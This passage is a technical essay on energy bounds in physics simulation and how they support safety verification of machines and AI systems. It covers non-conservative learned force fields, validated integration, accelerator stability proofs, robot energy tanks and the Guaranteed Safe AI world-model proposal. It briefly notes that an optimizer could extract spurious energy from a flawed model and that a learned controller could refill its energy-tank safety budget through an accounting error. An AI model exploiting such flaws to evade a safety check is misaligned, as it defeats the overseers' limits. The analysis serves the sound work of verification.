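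In *The dark side of the forces*, Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024) measured the consequences by training two versions of the same network on liquid water, one that derived forces from an energy and one that predicted them directly. They then simulated water with no heat entering or leaving. The temperature fluctuated around its starting value with the energy-based forces, but rose by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second) with the direct forces. At that rate, the water would heat by about 7,000 degrees in a nanosecond. A general-purpose direct-force model called ORB heated the water about ten times faster.

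Ordinary thermal motion extracted extra energy in these simulations without any search for it, so an optimizer that could choose the path might extract considerably more.

Bigi and colleagues measured the fault without running a simulation. If forces come from an energy, a small movement of atom A changes the force on atom B exactly as a small movement of B changes the force on A. They scored each model's departure from this symmetry on a scale from 0 to 1. Their own direct-force model scored 0.004 and ORB scored 0.015. The example particle with the 1% sideways force would score 0.01, so it is about as non-conservative as these models. The departure was relatively larger for atoms further apart, which suggests that slow, collective motions would be affected most.

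Removing the extra heat doesn't correct the errors in the motion. Simulations often include a thermostat, which adjusts the particles' velocities to hold the temperature steady. A strong thermostat acting on each atom separately kept the water at the right temperature but slowed diffusion about fivefold. A thermostat acting only on the total kinetic energy disturbed the motion less and brought ORB's average temperature to within 1 degree of the target, but the hydrogen atoms were 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold. Rescaling the velocities to keep the total energy constant also stopped the runaway heating but left large errors in the motion.

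Bigi and colleagues found a better compromise, using a network that can predict both kinds of force. Their simulation used the fast direct forces at most steps and applied a correction from the energy-based forces every eighth step. The results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully energy-based simulation, and the run took only about 20% longer than with direct forces alone. A network can also be trained to predict forces directly, then fine-tuned to derive them from an energy.

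The symmetry test could also work for learned robot simulators. Motors and friction legitimately add and remove energy, so a designer would apply the test only to the forces that remain when the motors are off and the robot is at rest. Passing it would show that the model's gravity and spring forces do not create energy, but the model's rod could still be 10% too short.

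## What an energy bound proves to a safety verifier

A safety verifier is a person or program that has to show that a system stays within stated limits. If the model's energy function is right and the integrator keeps the energy error below a known limit, the verifier can argue from energy alone. If the energy can't exceed E, the system can reach only states with energy at most E, so any property shared by all those states holds throughout the motion.

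### From an energy limit to speeds, heights and angles

A pendulum with a 1-kilogram bob on a light rod of length L = 1 metre has 2 joules more energy than when it hangs at rest. This extra energy is E = mv²/2 + mgy, where m is the bob's mass, v is its speed and y is its height above the lowest point. Neither term can be negative, so neither can exceed 2 joules. The speed is at most √(2E/m) = 2 metres per second, and the height is at most E/(mg) = 0.204 metres. Because y = L(1 − cos θ), the rod's angle θ from the vertical never exceeds about 37°.

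If the simulator's energy error can reach 0.1 joules, the same formulas with 2.1 joules give limits of 2.05 metres per second, 0.214 metres and about 38°. The limits change little because speed grows only with the square root of energy.

The exact pendulum never exceeds 2 joules, so the verifier could have proved the tighter limits without running a simulation. The integrator's error matters when the verifier uses simulated states as evidence. A check that flagged every simulated speed above 2 metres per second would raise false alarms unless it allowed for the extra 0.1 joules.

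A verifier can also start from the least energy that an unsafe state can have. The bob needs 2.87 joules to reach 45°, so a bound of 2.1 joules rules out a collision with anything at that angle. An energy bound limits forces too. A bob that runs into a springy stop of stiffness k can compress it only until the stop has stored all the energy E, so the force is at most √(2kE). For a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre and an energy of 2.1 joules, that limit is 205 newtons.

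An energy bound can also show that a body stays in one region. A ball in a valley can't leave without enough energy to cross the lowest pass. This relies on the ball moving continuously. A simulated ball moves in jumps, so it could land in the next valley with its energy unchanged. The verifier therefore also needs a limit on how far the ball moves in one step. A ball moving at 2.05 metres per second covers about 2 centimetres in a 10-millisecond step, so it can't jump a ridge wider than that.

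The bound gets weaker the more parts the machine has, because all the energy could go to the lightest part, as in the earlier example of the torso and the hand.

### Claims that depend on timing

The pendulum has the same energy at every point of its swing, so a verifier can't tell from the energy where the bob is at a given time. At this amplitude, a full swing takes 2.06 seconds. With a phase error of 1%, about the error Störmer–Verlet produces for a spring at ωh = 0.5, the simulated bob is 0.2 seconds early after ten swings. Near the lowest point, the bob travels about 38 centimetres in 0.2 seconds. The simulation could therefore show the bob clearing a closing door that the real bob would hit.

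An energy bound can rule out a collision between two moving bodies if their reachable regions don't overlap. Suppose two of these pendulums hang 1.4 metres apart. With 2.1 joules, each bob can reach 0.62 metres sideways, so the bobs can't meet if they are less than 16 centimetres across. If the pendulums hang 1 metre apart, the regions overlap and the bound can't rule out a collision, because the bobs stay a metre apart when they swing in step but collide when they swing in opposite directions with the same energy.

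| Safety claim | Does an energy bound settle it? |
|---|---|
| No part exceeds a speed limit | Yes, if the limit allows for the lightest part taking all the energy |
| A height, angle or spring stretch stays below a limit | Yes |
| The force on a springy stop stays below a limit | Yes |
| A body stays in its valley or doesn't tip over | Yes, if no single step can carry it across the ridge |
| Two moving bodies never meet | Only if their reachable regions don't overlap |
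| A gap is clear when something passes through | Only if nothing has enough energy to reach the gap |
| A body is at a given place at a given second | No |
| A task finishes before a deadline | No |

Where energy doesn't settle the claim, the verifier needs a bound on the trajectory itself.

### From a theorem to a certificate

The energy error of at most 0.1 joules in the pendulum example was an assumption. The theorem for symplectic integrators doesn't supply that number, because its constants C and c depend on the system. The constant c matters most, since the guarantee lasts for a time of e^(c/2h). If time is measured in seconds and h = 0.01, the guarantee lasts about 5 × 10²¹ seconds with c = 1, which is longer than the age of the universe, but only 148 seconds with c = 0.1.

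Accelerator physicists use a related result, Nekhoroshev's theorem, to estimate how many turns a particle stays near its path in a ring. *Advances on the modelling of the time evolution of dynamic aperture* (2019) treats the theorem's constants largely as parameters to fit, and notes that the theorem's expression for one of them may not be the best possible. A formula with fitted constants can predict well, but it is no longer a proven bound.

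Rounding is a smaller problem. If each step involves 1,000 operations, each wrong by one part in 10¹⁶ and all in the same direction, the energy is wrong by one part in 10 million after a million steps. A strict proof still has to account for rounding, because a theorem about real numbers doesn't automatically cover the numbers a computer stores. *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes this complaint about proofs for neural networks.

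Contact and motors undermine the argument more seriously. Contact violates the theorem's conditions, as in the bouncing ball example. With motors, even an integrator that satisfies the power balance exactly can support a false certificate, because the work a motor does depends on the timing of the motion.

Suppose a motor pushes a frictionless spring at exactly its real resonant frequency, and the verifier simulates it with the implicit midpoint rule at ωh = 0.5. The simulated spring oscillates 2% too slowly, so the pushes soon fall out of phase with it. Its amplitude never exceeds about 50 times the stretch that a steady force of the same size would produce. The real amplitude passes that level within 16 cycles and keeps growing. After 47 cycles, it is about three times the simulated maximum, with about nine times the energy.

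### Checking the balance, or enclosing the path

A verifier can avoid the unknown constants by checking the power balance as the simulation runs and keeping a running total of the energy error. If the total never exceeds 0.1 joules, and the program correctly accounts for the work done by contacts and motors, the verifier has a bound for that run that includes them. The bound does not apply to other starting states, and it would not have revealed the resonance error.

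Validated integration bounds the trajectory by replacing each number with an interval that certainly contains it and rounding the endpoints outwards after every calculation. At each step, the program first looks for a box that the exact solution can't leave during that step. For a spring with k = 1, starting at q = 1 and p = 0 with a step of 0.1, the program could try the box with q between 0.98 and 1 and p between −0.11 and 0. The rate of change of q equals p, so q can fall by at most 0.011. The momentum changes at the rate −q, so it can fall by at most 0.1. Both stay within their ranges, which proves that the exact solution stays in the box. The program then narrows the result with a Taylor series, using the box to bound the omitted terms.

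The intervals can grow even when the possible states don't spread out. On the spring, a square of possible states rotates in phase space. After a step of 0.1, the square is slightly tilted, and the smallest upright box around it is 9.5% wider than the square. If the program encloses the states in a new upright box at every step, the box is about 300 times wider after one swing. An uncertainty of 1 millimetre becomes 30 centimetres, then 90 metres after the second swing. Shorter steps make this worse because the program draws more boxes per swing.

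In *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005) name this wrapping effect as one of the main reasons error bounds become too pessimistic or the integration breaks down. Another is the dependency problem, in which interval arithmetic treats two appearances of the same unknown as if they could take different values, so x − x doesn't come out as zero.

Taylor models, which Martin Berz and his co-workers developed, reduce both problems. They describe the final state as a polynomial in the starting state plus a small interval that bounds the polynomial's error. The polynomial can follow a tilted or curved set, and equal terms cancel before the program computes any bounds. Makino's *Rigorous Integration of Maps and Long-Term Stability* (1997) encloses one full circuit of the same spring to within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, using 72 steps. Störmer–Verlet with the same step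 size would end the circuit about 0.002 from the correct position. Each Taylor-model step takes far more computation, but it proves that the true state lies within the computed bounds.

Chaos still limits validated simulation. In *Monitoring Temporal Properties using Interval Analysis* (2016), a validated simulation of the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic example, fails after 25 units of time because the enclosure blows up. An ordinary solver would keep producing a path, possibly a wrong one. The failure is more useful to a verifier because it shows when the simulation stops providing evidence.

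| Method | What it bounds | Which starting states | Contact and motors | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-time theorem | Energy error | All those whose motion stays in a bounded region | Not covered | Nobody has computed the constants |
| Run-time power balance | Energy error | Only the one simulated | Covered, if the program counts all work and dissipation | Misses errors in timing |
| Validated integration | Distance from the model's exact path | All those in a chosen box | Smooth motor forces covered; contact requires enclosing the moment of impact too | The enclosure becomes too wide to use |

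### The precedent in accelerator physics

Designers of particle accelerators needed guarantees over times far too long for enclosing a path step by step. In a storage ring, particles circulate for hours between magnets, and a slow outward drift eventually takes them into the wall. Makino and Berz (2017), in *Verified Computations Using Taylor Models and Their Applications*, use the Tevatron near Chicago as their example. It had to store particles for about ten hours. At nearly the speed of light round a 6.28-kilometre ring, that is about 1.7 billion turns. (Their slides give 20 billion, because they count ten hours as 400,000 seconds.)

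The solution was to bound the drift of a nearly constant quantity. In *Long-Term Stability of Orbits in Storage Rings*, Warnock and Ruth (1990) numerically followed many orbits for a limited number of turns, measured how much such a quantity changed, and predicted stability for a much longer time. This is good evidence, but the quantity might change more on an orbit they didn't follow.

Berz and Hoffstätter (1994), in *Exact Bounds on the Long Term Stability of Weakly Nonlinear Systems*, replaced the sample of orbits with a bound over the whole region. They described one turn of the ring by a polynomial that gives a particle's new state from its old one. They then changed coordinates so that the motion in each direction became almost a circle, whose radius r is nearly constant. If r never changes by more than Δr in one turn, a particle that starts inside r_min needs at least

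N = (r_max − r_min)/Δr

turns to reach r_max. With r_max = 1, r_min = 0.5 and Δr = 10⁻⁶, that is 500,000 turns. Dividing the region into thin rings and bounding Δr in each one gives a larger number, since the drift is usually smaller near the centre.

The hard part is proving that Δr, the change in r, is small everywhere, because it is a difference between large terms that almost cancel. COSY INFINITY's project page *Normal Form Defect* describes such functions as having up to a million terms. In one of Makino's tests, sampling found values no larger than about 4 × 10⁻⁵. Plain interval arithmetic could prove only that the values lay between −4.5 and 4.8, while Taylor models gave a bound of about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

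Berz and Hoffstätter used a form of interval arithmetic that removes the cancelling terms. The table compares it with ordinary intervals and an estimate from sampling. The ring is the PSR II, a design proposed by Los Alamos National Laboratory.

| System and order of the approximation | Proved with ordinary intervals | Proved with their method | Estimated by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, order 3 | 11,252 | 743,667 | 849,195 |
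| Pendulum, order 7 | 11,306 | 432 billion | 637 billion |
| PSR II ring, order 3 | 179 | 16,137 | 38,385 |
| PSR II ring, order 8 | 171 | 1.0 million | 2.2 million |

For the pendulum, the numbers are time steps instead of turns. On a 1-metre pendulum, 432 billion steps cover more than 4,000 years of motion. A swing that starts at half the maximum amplitude provably can't grow to the full 0.1 radians in that time. The exact pendulum's swing would never grow that large, so the guarantee is still conservative, but it lasts long enough for any practical purpose.

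Their proofs covered the polynomial but not the full equations of the ring because, as Makino points out, nobody could yet bound the terms that the polynomial left out. They also sometimes ignored rounding where they judged it harmless. Makino's validated integration was meant to bound those terms. In *Rigorous Global Optimization for Parameter Estimates and Long-Term Stability Bounds*, Makino and Berz (2006) announced rigorous estimates for the Tevatron, among other computations on more than 2,000 processors, but the conference proceedings contain only the abstract. Weisskopf later used related methods in a thesis on the storage ring of Fermilab's muon g−2 experiment.

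The accelerator method restricts the motion much more tightly than an energy bound does, because it has a nearly constant quantity for each degree of freedom. Designers can also use these quantities to improve a machine. Li, Xu and Hao (2025), in *Construction of approximate invariants for non-integrable Hamiltonian systems*, treated fluctuation in these quantities as a measure of chaos and reduced it to enlarge an accelerator's stable region. Their result is numerical, not a proof, but it is an example of optimizing a machine towards motion that is easier to bound.

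A robot is much harder to verify than the ring, which repeats the same smooth motion every turn, has only a few degrees of freedom and depends only weakly on the nonlinear terms. A legged robot with a state of 52 numbers also has contacts and motors. Dividing each number's range into just ten intervals would give 10⁵² boxes to check.

### Energy limits on real robots

Roboticists use a simpler approach and limit the energy a controller can use. *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems* (Califano, Rashad and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard method. The program keeps a number T, called an energy tank. It subtracts the work the motors do on the robot from T and adds the work they absorb. When T falls below a small reserve, the program disconnects the controller. In the paper's example, a constant force of 1 newton accelerates a 1-kilogram mass from a tank holding 1 joule. The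 tank is empty after 1.4 seconds, when the mass is moving at 1.4 metres per second.

The robot's energy then can't exceed its starting energy plus the energy in the tank, unless something outside pushes it or someone refills the tank. A pendulum that starts at rest with a 2-joule tank can't exceed 2 metres per second, whatever the controller does. The limit also fixes the resonance failure, because it applies to the work done on the real machine, however the controller times its pushes.

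The program has to measure that work accurately for the tank. Suppose a controller holds its force constant for 1 millisecond at a time, and the program calculates the work from the velocity at the start of each period. This repeats explicit Euler's accounting error. If the controller alternately pushes and pulls a free 100-gram mass with 10 newtons, the tank gains a spurious 0.5 joules per second, so a learned controller could refill its safety budget this way. Multiplying the force by the measured displacement avoids the error, since the force is constant during each period.

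Califano and colleagues criticize how roboticists use energy tanks. The usual aim is to make the robot passive, like the virtual wall in haptics, but they object that a passive robot can still release all the tank's energy in a short burst. If a 2-kilogram arm receives 20 joules in 0.05 seconds, it reaches 4.5 metres per second at an average power of 400 watts. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (2023) likewise describes a carelessly designed tank as giving a kind of stability unconnected to any safety guarantee. One remedy is to add "power valves" that limit how fast energy leaves the tank. *Energy Tank-Based Policies for Robust Aerial Physical Interaction with Moving Objects* (2022) applies this remedy to flying robots.

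Walking is a harder case because it needs a continuous supply of energy. If a 60-kilogram robot uses 100 watts for ten minutes, its tank needs 60,000 joules. Unless the verifier subtracts the energy lost along the way, the bound would allow the robot to move at 45 metres per second. The verifier therefore has to measure these losses and update the bound as the robot walks. Califano and colleagues similarly recommend using tanks to observe energy and power instead of automatically restoring passivity. They also ask why anyone should add a tank to a control action that another method has already made safe.

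### Proofs against a world model

Some AI researchers want to extend this kind of argument to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components: a world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification in the model, or bounds the probability that it does.

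Dalrymple and colleagues say the world model should cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more behaviour than can really occur. It should also represent its own uncertainty and the conditions under which it applies, and people should be able to audit it or monitor it at run time. They rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, and a probabilistic causal model that experts have fully audited is at level 3. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physical laws, meaning a simplified description that leaves out no real behaviour.

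By this standard, a simulated trajectory is weak evidence even when its energy is exactly right, because it is a single path with an unknown error. The energy limit for the pendulum is much closer to a sound abstraction. It leaves out almost everything about the motion, but if its assumptions hold, the real bob can't leave the set of states the limit allows. Validated integration also produces a sound set, though only for the equations it is given.

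A verifier can account for some of the model's errors by using ranges of parameter values instead of single values. For the earlier pendulum with the wrong rod length, a verifier that allowed any length from 0.9 to 1.1 metres would have calculated a top speed of 3.28 metres per second and would not have certified the limit of 3.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and each step is 1 millisecond, this lower bound is 99% for ten seconds and 2.7% for an hour. The value of ε must hold for the states that an optimizer chooses, not just for typical motion.

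The main objection is that a proof covers only the model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* uses the Perseverance Mars lander as an example. Engineers verified that bugs wouldn't make its software fail, but this proved nothing about the physics of the landing. The article cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software. It also argues that for most of the AI threats that worry people, nobody can measure the starting conditions well enough. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

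A commenter on the *Limitations* article replies that it argues against a stronger claim than some of the proposals make. For instance, it is much easier to show that a DNA synthesizer can't produce certain listed pathogens than to simulate the effect of arbitrary DNA on a human body. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. Making the assumptions explicit is useful, but it doesn't make them true. Someone can check the assumptions about the pendulum with a scale and a ruler, but the list for a robot among people is much longer and partly unknown.

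More recent work puts more weight on testing the model against the world. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that an agent should keep measuring how far its learned model departs from its environment and update its guarantees accordingly. In one example, a warehouse robot's model predicts that a shortcut is safe because the robot has rarely been there and has never seen the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark that route as uncertified. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't test the whole scheme. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, warns that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, evaluation, execution and feedback. An integrator affects only the part that predicts motion.

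Bounding one kind of error still helps, because it narrows what people have to test. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) shows this in small puzzle environments, where a program learns explicit rules by acting and then proves their consequences in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. If a proved prediction fails, one of the learned rules must be wrong, because Lean has already checked the reasoning. The faulty rule is much easier to find in these environments than it would be for a robot, because actions are discrete and feedback is immediate and observable.

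The same inference works for the pendulum. Suppose its certificate allows a speed of up to 2.05 metres per second, including 0.1 joules for integrator error, and a sensor on the real bob records 2.2. At that speed the bob has at least 2.42 joules, 0.32 more than the certificate allows. If the bound on the integrator is sound, integrator error can't explain the difference, so the engineer can skip shortening the time step and check the release height, the mass, the sensor and anything that might have pushed the bob.
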